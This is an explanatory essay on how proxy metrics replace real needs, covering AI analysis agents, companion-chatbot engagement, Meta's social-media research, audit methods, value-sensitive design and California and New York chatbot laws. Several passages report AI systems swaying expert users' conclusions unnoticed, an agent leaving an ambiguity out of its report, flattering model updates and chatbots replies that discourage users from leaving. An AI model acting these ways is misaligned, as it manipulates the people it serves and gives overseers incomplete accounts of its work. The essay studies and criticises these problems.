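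The agent also had an assigned lean on the final recommendation, but the direct effect of that lean was smaller and not statistically significant (17 percentage points, p = 0.069). Even so, in an unplanned analysis by Herdağdelen and colleagues, the four earlier leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. When explaining their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

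In the earlier experiment by Guo and colleagues, students shifted towards whichever target had the higher accuracy figure. The experts in this trial had no accuracy figures, but one side of an argument was enough to sway them.

The participants had little reason to resist the agents, because both options were defensible and they knew the methods but not farming. The agents also had instructions to take a side, which may have made them more persuasive than usual. But an agent without such instructions isn't neutral either. KIberblick reported that it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams use one model, they could all reach the same conclusion and mistake this for independent agreement. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the researchers also raised this danger.

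Specifying the measure in the request removes one of these choices but leaves many others. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI agents the same data, the same hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and the agents still reached opposite conclusions. Agents whose request encouraged them to look for supporting results backed the hypothesis more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Human teams disagree too. In an earlier study of whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, 20 of 29 teams found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not. With AI agents, however, a company can cheaply run hundreds of analyses and keep the one it likes.

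### The case for letting the agent decide

People use agents so that they don't have to make every decision. A request that specified everything would be almost as long as the program itself. Records of real Claude Code sessions suggest that users keep most of the larger decisions and delegate the details. Anthropic summarises this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. In a typical session, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, according to sensemaker's *coding agents reward expertise*.

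Delegation can also improve the work. IT之家 reported that in the farming task, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analysis that leans towards a defensible measure is usually better than one with a serious error.

A planning decision can look like an execution decision. Whether new data may overwrite a name seems like a coding detail until someone's name changes. In the hotline case, choosing which records to train on takes one line of code, but it determines which children the county will investigate.

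An agent could ask about every such choice, but questions have a cost. If p is the probability that the agent's guess is wrong, L is the loss from a wrong guess and c is the cost of interrupting the user, then it should ask only when

p × L > c

If guesses are wrong 5% of the time and answering a question takes the user two minutes, asking is worthwhile only if a wrong guess would waste more than 40 minutes. Most choices in a program don't meet that threshold. The choice of the hotline's target easily does, since the loss would fall on children who have no part in the conversation. Anthropic found that people who knew their subject recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings, so a wrong guess may do more damage to a beginner, who is also less able to answer a technical question.

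*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested how well coding agents ask clarifying questions. The researchers took 750 programming problems and made three unclear versions of each, by removing the goal, removing technical conditions or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A scripted user answered the agents' questions. The best of the eleven systems tested, which were mostly from 2025, was GPT5-Coder. It identified 66% of the missing conditions in its first reply and 95% by the end of the conversation. It resolved them after an average of 1.5 turns, while Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4.

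So even fairly old models could ask useful questions without dragging out the conversation. But the efficiency measure counts turns, not questions, so an agent that sends ten questions in one message scores as well as one that sends a single question. Because all the problems were deliberately unclear, the benchmark also can't show whether an agent would avoid asking questions when the request was already clear, which matters a great deal to someone who uses the agent all day.

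The ability to ask the user also helps little if the agent has already settled the question itself. In the cattrs task, the agent described the requirement in its report as "ambiguous about whether new data may overwrite an already-structured field". The user could have resolved this in a few seconds, but the agent did not mention it until the researchers asked.

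## Why the substitution goes unnoticed, and how to test for it

When a product has replaced a need with a metric, its makers may never notice, because every figure they look at can keep improving.

### What hides the failure

A team that trains its product on a proxy often judges it by the same proxy. In the click-trained ranking system that Pandey describes, users' reactions to sensational items became training data, so the next version showed more such items. The model still predicted clicks accurately. Figures such as retention were falling, but other teams owned them and sampled them less often. Another of Pandey's systems began to recommend very repetitive content while its AU-ROC stayed above 0.85. The team took a week or two to notice because nobody was monitoring variety.

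Users may not complain, because they are often satisfied at the time. A lonely person feels better at the end of a chat, and the Turkish pupils with the plain chatbot thought they had learned as much as anyone else. To notice the failure, users would have to compare how things went with how they would have gone otherwise.

Harm that takes months to appear is hard to trace to a product, and the people it affects may be missing from the data. An app's records, for instance, don't show why someone deleted it. Adebamowo and colleagues point out that health records may list patients as not having a disease when nobody tested them for it. A model trained on those records can learn that people with poor access to tests are rarely ill, and an accuracy check on the same records will count its errors as correct.

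People can also forget the original goal once someone is responsible for the metric. If one manager is responsible for minutes of conversation and nobody is responsible for reducing loneliness, new staff will learn the metric without hearing why anyone chose it. Public agencies have the same problem. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, developers test the accuracy of most systems that guide official decisions, but nobody is accountable for whether those systems improve people's lives.

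### Whether companies really didn't know

Some of these failures were hidden. XiaoIce's team could not have worked out from its logs how the chatbot affected loneliness. Others went unnoticed because nobody checked. OpenAI could have tested its update for flattery before releasing it, and Wisconsin's education department could have recorded what help pupils received.

In 2020, Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, which studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook. After a week, these people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to company documents that American school districts quoted in a lawsuit. The districts' lawyers allege that Meta then ended the research, kept the findings to itself and told Congress it could not quantify harm to teenage girls. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence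 of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that one employee feared Meta's silence would make it look like the tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet.

Meta says it stopped the research because the method was flawed. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, blamed "expectation effects", according to Fast Company. People who already believe Facebook is bad for them may say they feel better after leaving it, whether or not they do. This is a real weakness, since nobody can quit Facebook without knowing it, but it is a better reason to improve the study than to end the work. A Meta researcher also maintained that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. However, the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which documents to quote, and Stone accused them of cherry-picking. Meta also took part in a much larger and better-designed experiment the same year.

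Later documents suggest that the company's interest in such research weakened. Hughes and Swift (2026) report in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* that in September 2021 Mark Zuckerberg asked his senior managers whether Meta should stop studying mental health harms to its users. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, the company rebuffed internal efforts to study its effect on teenagers' health. In *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, the philosopher of science O'Connor (2026) sees evidence in the documents of explicit plans to bias studies through their design. If she is right, a study by the company offers little assurance unless outsiders can see how it chose the participants, the outcome and the length of the study.

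If nobody could have seen the harm, the remedy is an experiment. If nobody asked about it, requiring a measurement before launch may be enough. But if a company measures harm and carries on, as the K.G.M. documents also suggest happened, someone outside the company needs a right to the results.

### Is "minutes of conversation" a valid measure?

A measure should first be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when the thing it measures hasn't changed. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach give the example of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching can hardly have changed that much. Minutes of conversation probably have a similar weakness. A student may chat for six hours one week and one hour the next because of an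 exam, while being just as lonely in both.

Jacobs and Wallach then divide construct validity into seven aspects. The table applies each aspect to minutes of conversation with a companion chatbot, used as a measure of relief from loneliness.

| Type of validity | What it asks | Minutes of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Yes. A long, warm chat looks like comfort. |
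| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct, and only that? | No. It leaves out how the person feels the next day and includes time spent out of boredom. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? | Apparently not. In the four-week ChatGPT study, people who talked for longer ended up lonelier on a questionnaire. |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up other things? | Yes. An expressive voice lengthened ChatGPT conversations by about 40% without clearly changing loneliness. |
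| Predictive | Does it predict related things that are not part of the measure? | Not in the expected direction. People who talked for longer went on to socialise less. |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what we have good reason to believe about the construct? | Probably not. Making a friend should relieve loneliness, but someone who does so may chat less, which would count as less relief. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the measure? | A team has a reason to keep replies that discourage users from leaving. |

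Minutes do well only on face validity, the weakest of the seven tests. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) explains that face validity is necessary for a measure to be valid, but not sufficient. The case against minutes isn't conclusive, because the ChatGPT participants chose how long to talk.

A careless team could get a reassuring result on convergent validity by comparing minutes of use with messages sent and return visits. The three would probably agree closely because they all measure engagement. *Measurement and Fairness* warns that agreement with unvalidated measures gives a false sense of security.

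### An audit in six steps

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a companion chatbot, advertised as a remedy for loneliness, has replaced that need with minutes of conversation. The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the need as a change in the user's life. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* recommends a program logic model, a chart that connects an organisation's resources and activities to short-term results and then to its ultimate goals. If the last box says "more active users", or if colleagues fill it in differently, the team may already have lost sight of the need. This costs a few meetings and some interviews with users.
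2. Measure the need directly in a random sample. The online learning company did this when it checked its estimates against real reading-test scores. Here the auditor would give a loneliness questionnaire to, say, 500 users, twice. The warning sign is that loneliness falls no more among people who chat a lot than among people who chat a little. At $10 per person each time, the payments come to $10,000.
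3. Compare users with similar people who have nothing, or a simple alternative such as a journal, and assign people to the groups at random. For a public agency, the alternative is what *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* calls the "bureaucratic counterfactual", the manual rules that staff would apply without a predictive model. If the chatbot produces many hours of conversation but no more relief than the journal, minutes have replaced the need. This is usually the most expensive step.
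4. Train a model on a second plausible target and see what changes rank, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with cost and illness. One model might predict whether the user writes back, and another whether the user is less lonely a week later. A reply such as "Enjoy dinner with your sister" could come last on one list and near the top of the other. A large difference shows that the choice of target matters, but not which target is right. With enough data from the second step, this costs a few days of staff time and computing.
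5. Follow up after several weeks, and include people who have stopped. Suppose 60 of 100 users are still chatting after six weeks and are 5 points less lonely, while the 40 who left are 5 points lonelier. A survey of current users would report an improvement of 5 points, but the true average is 1. Relief that has vanished by the follow-up is also a sign of substitution. The main cost is time, which can be considerable. A trial that found a gain of 7 percentage points in graduation rates from data-driven advising at Georgia State University ran for six years.
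6. Ask users whether they regret the time they spent. If heavy users often wish they had stopped sooner, minutes are a bad guide to what they wanted. The question costs almost nothing to add to a survey, but an absence of regret doesn't clear the product, because users can't report a harm they haven't noticed.

The cost of the third step depends on how small an effect the auditor wants to detect. A common rule of thumb for comparing two equal groups is

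people per group ≈ 16/d²

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. A difference of 0.2 needs about 400 people per group, but one of 0.06 needs about 4,400. A start-up could afford the smaller trial, while only a large company or a funded research team is likely to manage the other.

What people write down in the first step can decide whether a product passes. Adebamowo and colleagues argue that a conventional validity check would have approved the health algorithm that predicted cost, because cost is a good measure of how much care people use. But *Measurement and Fairness* uses validity checks to find fault with the same kind of algorithm, because it defines the construct as how much care people need. An auditor who accepts the company's description of its goal may therefore approve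 a product that accurately measures the wrong thing.

Not every product needs all six steps. For health research, Adebamowo and colleagues propose a short screening question for most studies and a full review only when the claims are weighty, such as those about clinical use. The maker of a chatbot sold as a pastime might need only the first and last steps, while the maker of one advertised as relieving loneliness should have to do all six. Adebamowo and colleagues also want the consequences to be graded, so that if a representation can't support a broad claim but can support a narrower one, the claim is narrowed. A chatbot that did no better than a journal at relieving loneliness could still be sold as entertainment, but without that promise.

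### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments of the kind that the third step requires took place before the 2020 American election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) estimates what happened when people left either platform for six weeks. Meta's researchers worked on the project with unpaid academics, who had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block the results.

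Meta put invitations at the top of users' feeds and asked people how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts. Those who would accept $25 a week could join. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks, and paid the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week. At the start and the end, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

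Comparison with the one-week group partly addresses Meta's complaint about expectation effects. Both groups knew the study was about leaving the platform, and both left for a while, so a general belief that leaving is healthy should have affected both. But people who stayed away for six weeks may have expected more improvement than those who stayed away for one.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
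| People in the main analysis | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in emotional state, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| New position of a person who started at the 50th percentile | 52.4th | 51.6th |
| Change in daily time on the platform | −37 minutes | −20 minutes |
| Change in daily time on all phone apps | −9 minutes | No clear change |

The Facebook result is statistically solid, but the Instagram result is not significant once the researchers allow for the 61 outcomes they tested. Both effects are small. The average change across the two platforms and three questions is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook effect is about a fifth of the average effect of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

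The effects were larger for some people. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations, while the effect of leaving Facebook came mainly from people over 35. Allcott and colleagues did not plan these comparisons in advance, so they need confirmation. Heavier users did not clearly benefit more from leaving, which suggests that minutes of use would be a poor proxy for harm as well as for benefit.

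The results also depend on what people did instead. Those who left Instagram spent the time on other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube, so the experiment compares Instagram with those apps rather than with time spent with friends. An auditor who pays people to give up a companion chatbot would have to record whether they contact friends or switch to another chatbot.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited finished the study, and those willing to leave for $25 a week may be the people who get least from the platform. The study also ran in the weeks before an election, which are unusual. But when Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to the same data, the answers were wrong in unpredictable directions, which logs could not have revealed. Such evidence is expensive. If everyone had stayed away as agreed, the payments for leaving would by themselves have come to about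 $2.1 million.

Smaller experiments have given mixed results. PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* describes a review that combined past experiments and found no significant change in positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. That doesn't necessarily contradict the 2020 result. One earlier experiment had only 151 people, far too few to detect an effect of 0.06.

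An earlier trial also examined whether people wanted the product back. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They spent more time watching television alone and more time with family and friends, and their wellbeing improved. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. After the experiment ended, they used Facebook much less than before and valued it less. They may have learned that they were better off without it, or they may have lost the habit. Either way, their earlier use did not reliably predict how much they would want Facebook after a break. The researchers conclude that the usual methods may overstate the benefit consumers get from it.

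Paying one person to leave a social media platform can't show what would happen if their friends left too. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, Sunstein (2026) argues that many people use social media because others do, and know they would be better off if everyone used it less. He also reports that people would pay far less to use a platform than they would demand to give it up. Part of that gap may be reluctance to give up something one already has. But a student whose whole class is on Instagram might reasonably refuse to leave alone and still prefer that nobody used it. To detect that preference, an auditor would have to ask users whether they would like everyone to use the product less, or run a trial in which whole classes leave together.

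## Value-sensitive design and other ways to keep the need in view

By the time an audit shows that minutes of conversation have replaced relief from loneliness as the goal, the company has built its product and probably depends on those minutes. Value-sensitive design, which researchers at the University of Washington have developed since the mid-1990s, brings people's values into a project from the start, when the objective is still easy to change. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", with examples ranging from friendship and education to morning tea. They quote the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who complained in 1972 that people had "abdicated to technology the very duty to formulate questions". CarCorp's team did something similar when it let the available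 data determine what it would predict.

### How the method works

In the conceptual investigation, a team works out whom the product affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. Direct stakeholders use the system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected by the system without using it. Designers often forget the indirect stakeholders. For example, designers of medical records systems have often considered the insurers, doctors and nurses who use the records but thought too little about the patients' privacy.

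The empirical investigation uses interviews, surveys, experiments or observation to study people, including whether they do what they say they do. The technical investigation studies the technology itself. For example, blurring the picture on a video link between offices protects privacy but tells colleagues less about who is in. A team can examine how an existing feature favours one value over another, or build a new feature to support a chosen value.

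Teams are supposed to go back and forth between the three. Friedman and other researchers did so in a project on cookies, the small files that let websites recognise a visitor. They began with the concept of informed consent and decided that it requires disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and a clear chance to agree or refuse. By these criteria, the main browsers improved between 1995 and 1999, but a newly installed one still accepted every cookie without telling the user. The researchers then modified the Mozilla browser so that a sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, with those from third parties in red.

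Trials of the new design led the researchers to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. People who get too many requests for consent may start to accept or refuse automatically, as often happens with cookie banners. The trials therefore changed the researchers' definition of the value as well as the interface.

### An invented example: a chatbot for people who live alone

Suppose a team wants to build a chatbot for lonely people over 70 who live alone. In the conceptual investigation, the team lists the user as a direct stakeholder. A daughter who phones every Sunday is an indirect one, because she may phone less once she thinks the chatbot is keeping her mother company. The team also has to define loneliness, perhaps as the gap between the company people have and the company they want. By that definition, someone with a full diary may be lonely, while someone content with one phone call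 a week isn't.

For the empirical investigation, the team interviews users and their relatives and asks a few people to keep a diary for two weeks. It might learn that evenings are the worst time, and that many people have old friends they want to phone but are afraid of being a nuisance. Once the team has a prototype, it tests whether people who use the prototype become less lonely than similar people who don't.

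These findings then change the technical choices:

| Technical choice | If the objective is conversation | If the objective is relief from loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Minutes per week | A monthly loneliness questionnaire, with enjoyable contact with other people as a weekly signal |
| Label for training replies | The user writes back | The user later reports getting in touch with someone |
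| Reply when the user leaves for lunch | A question that keeps the user talking | A friendly goodbye |
| What the chatbot remembers | Topics that led to long chats | A plan to ring a sister, so that it can ask how the call went |
| Notifications | A message after a day's absence | A reminder about the lunch club, if the user wants one |
| Rule for launching a new version | Launch if sessions get longer | Don't launch if loneliness rises, however long the sessions are |

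Contact with other people is also a proxy. A chatbot rewarded for every phone call could nag its users into calls that nobody enjoys, so the team needs the questionnaire as well. Some users will have nobody to call, or will only want company at night, and a product that keeps pushing them towards the lunch club would serve the team's idea of what they need.

The weekly signal also creates a conflict between accuracy and privacy. The app could count calls accurately by reading the phone's call log, but this would invade the privacy of the user and everyone they call. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat such conflicts as constraints on the design, and usually not as a choice of one value over the other. The team could ask users once a week whether they had enjoyed talking to anyone. The answers would be less accurate than a call log, but probably good enough to compare two versions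 of the chatbot.

### Whose values count, and who can act on them

One criticism of the method is that the designer still decides whose values count. Friedman and colleagues admit that for some products almost everyone could be an indirect stakeholder. As a rule of thumb, they give priority to indirect stakeholders whom the product affects strongly, and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. They also want representatives or advocates for people who may not be able to speak for themselves, such as children. This helps a team decide whom to ask, but not what to do when the answers conflict. If the mother wants to chat until midnight and the daughter wants her to sleep, the method calls for discussion but doesn't determine the outcome.

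A team can't settle which values to favour by interviewing people either. Friedman and colleagues themselves hold that facts alone, including facts about what people value, don't establish what anyone ought to do. A defender can reply that every product favours somebody's values, and that a team that has written down its choice can at least be challenged on it. That seems right, but it is a reason to be open about the choice and doesn't show that the team chose well.

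Critics also object to working from a list. Friedman and two colleagues offer a table of 13 values that often matter in design, including welfare, privacy, trust, autonomy and accountability. Designers who work from a list tend to find the values on it, and this one reflects the moral theories its compilers drew on. It omits friendship, love and warmth, which a lonely person is most likely to mention. The researchers name all three among the values they left out, and say that the table is only a prompt and that perhaps no list could be complete. Using it as a prompt is defensible, particularly if the team interviews people first.

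Friedman and colleagues make the bolder claim that people everywhere share some, though not all, values and that cultures express them differently. Inuit families living in an igloo, for example, had conventions that protected privacy without separate rooms. Friedman and colleagues present this claim as a finding of psychology and anthropology. Even if it is true, it gives a designer limited help. Everyone may value companionship, but a product team has to know whether a widower in a particular town would welcome a reminder to ring his brother.

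The most practical objection is that designers rarely control the business model. If the company earns more when people chat for longer, a designer who proposes the right-hand column of the table is asking it to give up income. Friedman and colleagues hope that attention to values will bring loyal customers and revenue, but accept that values sometimes conflict with economic aims and power. In those cases, they say, the method can still produce an alternative design. Staff, campaigners and politicians can point to that design when a company claims that its own was the only reasonable one.

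This is useful, but somebody with power has to listen. Facebook's researchers had evidence against the ranking weights for years before the company changed some of them. A designer without that power can still make some easy changes, such as having the product reply plainly when a user says goodbye, and can ask for a question about loneliness in the next user survey. Replacing minutes of use as the objective usually requires action by an executive, a regulator or a court.

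Little is known about whether value-sensitive design improves commercial products. Friedman and colleagues describe three projects: the modified browser, large screens that gave windowless offices a live view of the plaza outside, and a simulator for planning land use and transport. Only the first was complete when they wrote. Researchers have since applied the method elsewhere, including to implantable medical devices. These projects show that people can use the method, but to learn whether it works, researchers would have to compare teams that used it with similar teams that didn't and measure how their users fared.

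### Letting the people affected define the task

In value-sensitive design, designers study stakeholders and then decide. Participatory problem formulation lets the people affected help decide what the system should predict or increase, ideally before anyone has chosen the data. It belongs to the older tradition of participatory design, which Friedman and colleagues credit with techniques for evening out power between groups.

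One way to do this is to have people draw the causes of their problem as a diagram. Suppose a dozen older people draw an arrow from "the last bus leaves at six" to "I miss the evening events", then to "friends stop inviting me", and then to "I'm lonely". The group might conclude that it needs lifts home more than it needs a chatbot. A company that sells chatbots is unlikely to reach that formulation by itself. If a borrower had taken part in CarCorp's discussions, they would probably have asked whether a "good lead" could repay the loan.

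The method has drawbacks. The loneliest people are the least likely to come to a meeting, so those who do come may describe a milder problem. Participants can disagree as much as any other stakeholders. They may also choose a goal that nobody can measure, so the team has to look for a proxy again, though it will know what the proxy stands for. A company can also hold the meeting and then build what it had already planned. Participation changes the task only if the participants can block a formulation or the company has committed to theirs.

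### Training on what people say they value

Jonathan Stray and colleagues, who work on building human values into recommender systems, focus on a later step in the process, when the algorithm is trained. According to Kim and colleagues, Stray's group proposes that platforms train their algorithms on survey answers, much as YouTube did when it predicted viewers' star ratings.

Stray and colleagues also recognise a limit of existing surveys, which mostly ask about one item at a time. A platform can't ask about everything people see, the questions tire users, and an opinion about one video is weak evidence of what someone wants from the platform as a whole.

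The limit is more serious for a companion chatbot because loneliness isn't a property of any single reply. A team could ask each user once a month how lonely they feel, but if a user received 600 replies that month, the team couldn't tell from the answer which of them helped. It would need a great many users to learn anything about individual replies. It could more easily assign users at random to different versions of the chatbot and compare the groups' monthly answers.

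Survey results also depend on how the questions are written. Kim and colleagues contrast two studies of what people want from an algorithm, one that let them answer in their own words and one that gave them fixed categories, such as accuracy and divisiveness. Fixed categories make answers easy to compare but may leave out what matters most to the person answering. Open answers avoid this but are harder to turn into a ranking. The Twitter audit revealed another risk, since ranking tweets by what readers said they wanted removed many tweets from their political opponents.

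A dozen participants in a design process can decide that the goal is time with friends, but they can't score millions of replies a day. A model trained on survey answers can do the scoring, but it will be optimized for whatever the survey asked about, so a company could sensibly let the people affected choose the question and then train the model on the answers.

Giving users controls is simpler, but Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which people struggled to use such controls or didn't understand how their actions changed the feed.

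### Companion-chatbot laws in California and New York

All of these methods are voluntary, but several American states, including Colorado, have passed laws on chatbots. California and New York each passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025 and a stricter one for children in autumn 2026.

*Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) took effect in January 2026 and covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a published protocol for suicide and self-harm that includes referring users to a crisis line. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind that user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can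 sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

New York's earlier law, in force since November 2025, is similar. According to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), operators must detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell every user, at the start of a conversation and every three hours, that they aren't communicating with a human. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

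A good crisis referral may save a life, but these duties don't address whether the product relieves loneliness. Most Replika users know that it isn't human, and in De Freitas's experiments people felt better after talking to something they knew was a chatbot. A reminder every three hours also comes late compared with the 30-minute session limit that XiaoIce's team had set years earlier.

From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they have issued. This number is a poor proxy for users' safety because it rises when more users are in danger, but also when the company gets better at recognising danger or gains more customers. An earlier draft, as described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have revealed more by requiring operators to count expressions of suicidal thinking, including those the chatbot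 had prompted, and to undergo regular outside audits.

### The stricter laws for children

California's second law, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, deals with design. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) limits users under 18 to one hour per session and two hours a day by default, and turns off notifications and most memory of earlier conversations unless a parent changes the settings. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, flattering excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The rule against discouraging breaks covers much of what companion apps did when users said goodbye.

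Operators must find out each user's age or treat everyone as a child. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that the law defines a companion chatbot by what a system can do, not by how a company markets it, so it probably covers some general assistants too. Most of the new duties begin in July 2027. SB 243's rules for minors appear to lapse that January, which would leave a six-month gap.

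New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars operators from offering minors twelve "unsafe" features, including flattery, claims to have human emotions, unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and encouragement to keep secrets or withdraw from other people. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and the attorney general can seek the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

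One of the twelve mentions engagement directly, banning outputs that "optimize user engagement" in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company that trains its chatbot to prolong conversations but keeps its guardrails working would apparently comply.

The table sorts the main duties in the four laws by what they concern:

| Law | Warnings, reminders and crisis referral | Design of the product | Outcomes for users |
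|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | AI notice, suicide protocol, break reminders for minors | Measures against sexual material for minors | None |
| New York, 2025 law | Notice every three hours, crisis referral | None | None |
| California, Adam's Law (under 18) | AI notice, usage reminders, crisis protocol | Time limits, memory and notifications off, measures against manipulative replies | Assessment and reduction of foreseeable serious harm |
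| New York, 2026 law (under 18) | None | Twelve banned features | None |

Only Adam's Law comes close to imposing a duty about outcomes. Before releasing a new chatbot, an operator must assess the risk of certain harms to children, including severe psychological harm, and reasonably reduce any risk it finds. Independent audits start by 2029, though companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. But a chatbot that leaves a child as lonely as before does not cause severe harm. Operators must also test the product with children and parents every two years, but only to see whether they can find and use the safety features.

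California has twice considered going further. In 2025 the governor vetoed *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (California Legislature, 2025), which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. Drafts of SB 1119 collected by CalMatters (2026) included a duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of harm to minors, but the signed version omits it.

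A good argument for regulating features instead of outcomes is that features are easier to check. An inspector can say goodbye to a chatbot 200 times and read the replies, whereas measuring its effect on loneliness takes a trial with a comparison group. But rules about features can be vague. The policy analyst Justine Gluck asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" under New York's new law (reported in Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). For example, if a chatbot tells a 15-year-old that her essay is excellent, somebody has to decide whether that is flattery. An industry association made a similar complaint about the bill and wanted it to cover only children under 13 (Sepe, 2026, *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*).

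Such rules can also block a helpful design. New York's law bars a chatbot from using personal matters that a minor mentioned in an earlier session. So a companion for lonely teenagers could not ask whether a user had called the friend they were nervous about calling. The ban may still be right, because remembering such details also makes a chatbot harder to leave.

The two stricter laws do little for adults unless a company applies the children's rules to everyone. Otherwise, a lonely 75-year-old is entitled only to a notice and a crisis line. A law could require companies that advertise relief from loneliness to measure whether they provide it, as in the audit described earlier, and to publish the result, but none of the four laws does.

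### Enforcement in 2026

Little public information is available so far about enforcement of SB 243 or New York's 2025 law. Two prominent state actions in autumn 2026 relied on broader laws. In October, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection statutes, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, Levy reported. Several states had also been investigating Character.AI since a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide, and found possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law.

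Character.AI's parent company then went bankrupt. It had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, but the Illinois Attorney General warned that a buyer could reverse this (*Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The company also planned to auction users' private conversations on 1 December. According to the California Attorney General, these came from more than 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale. Adam's Law will forbid operators to sell children's personal information gathered through a companion chatbot, but not until July 2027.
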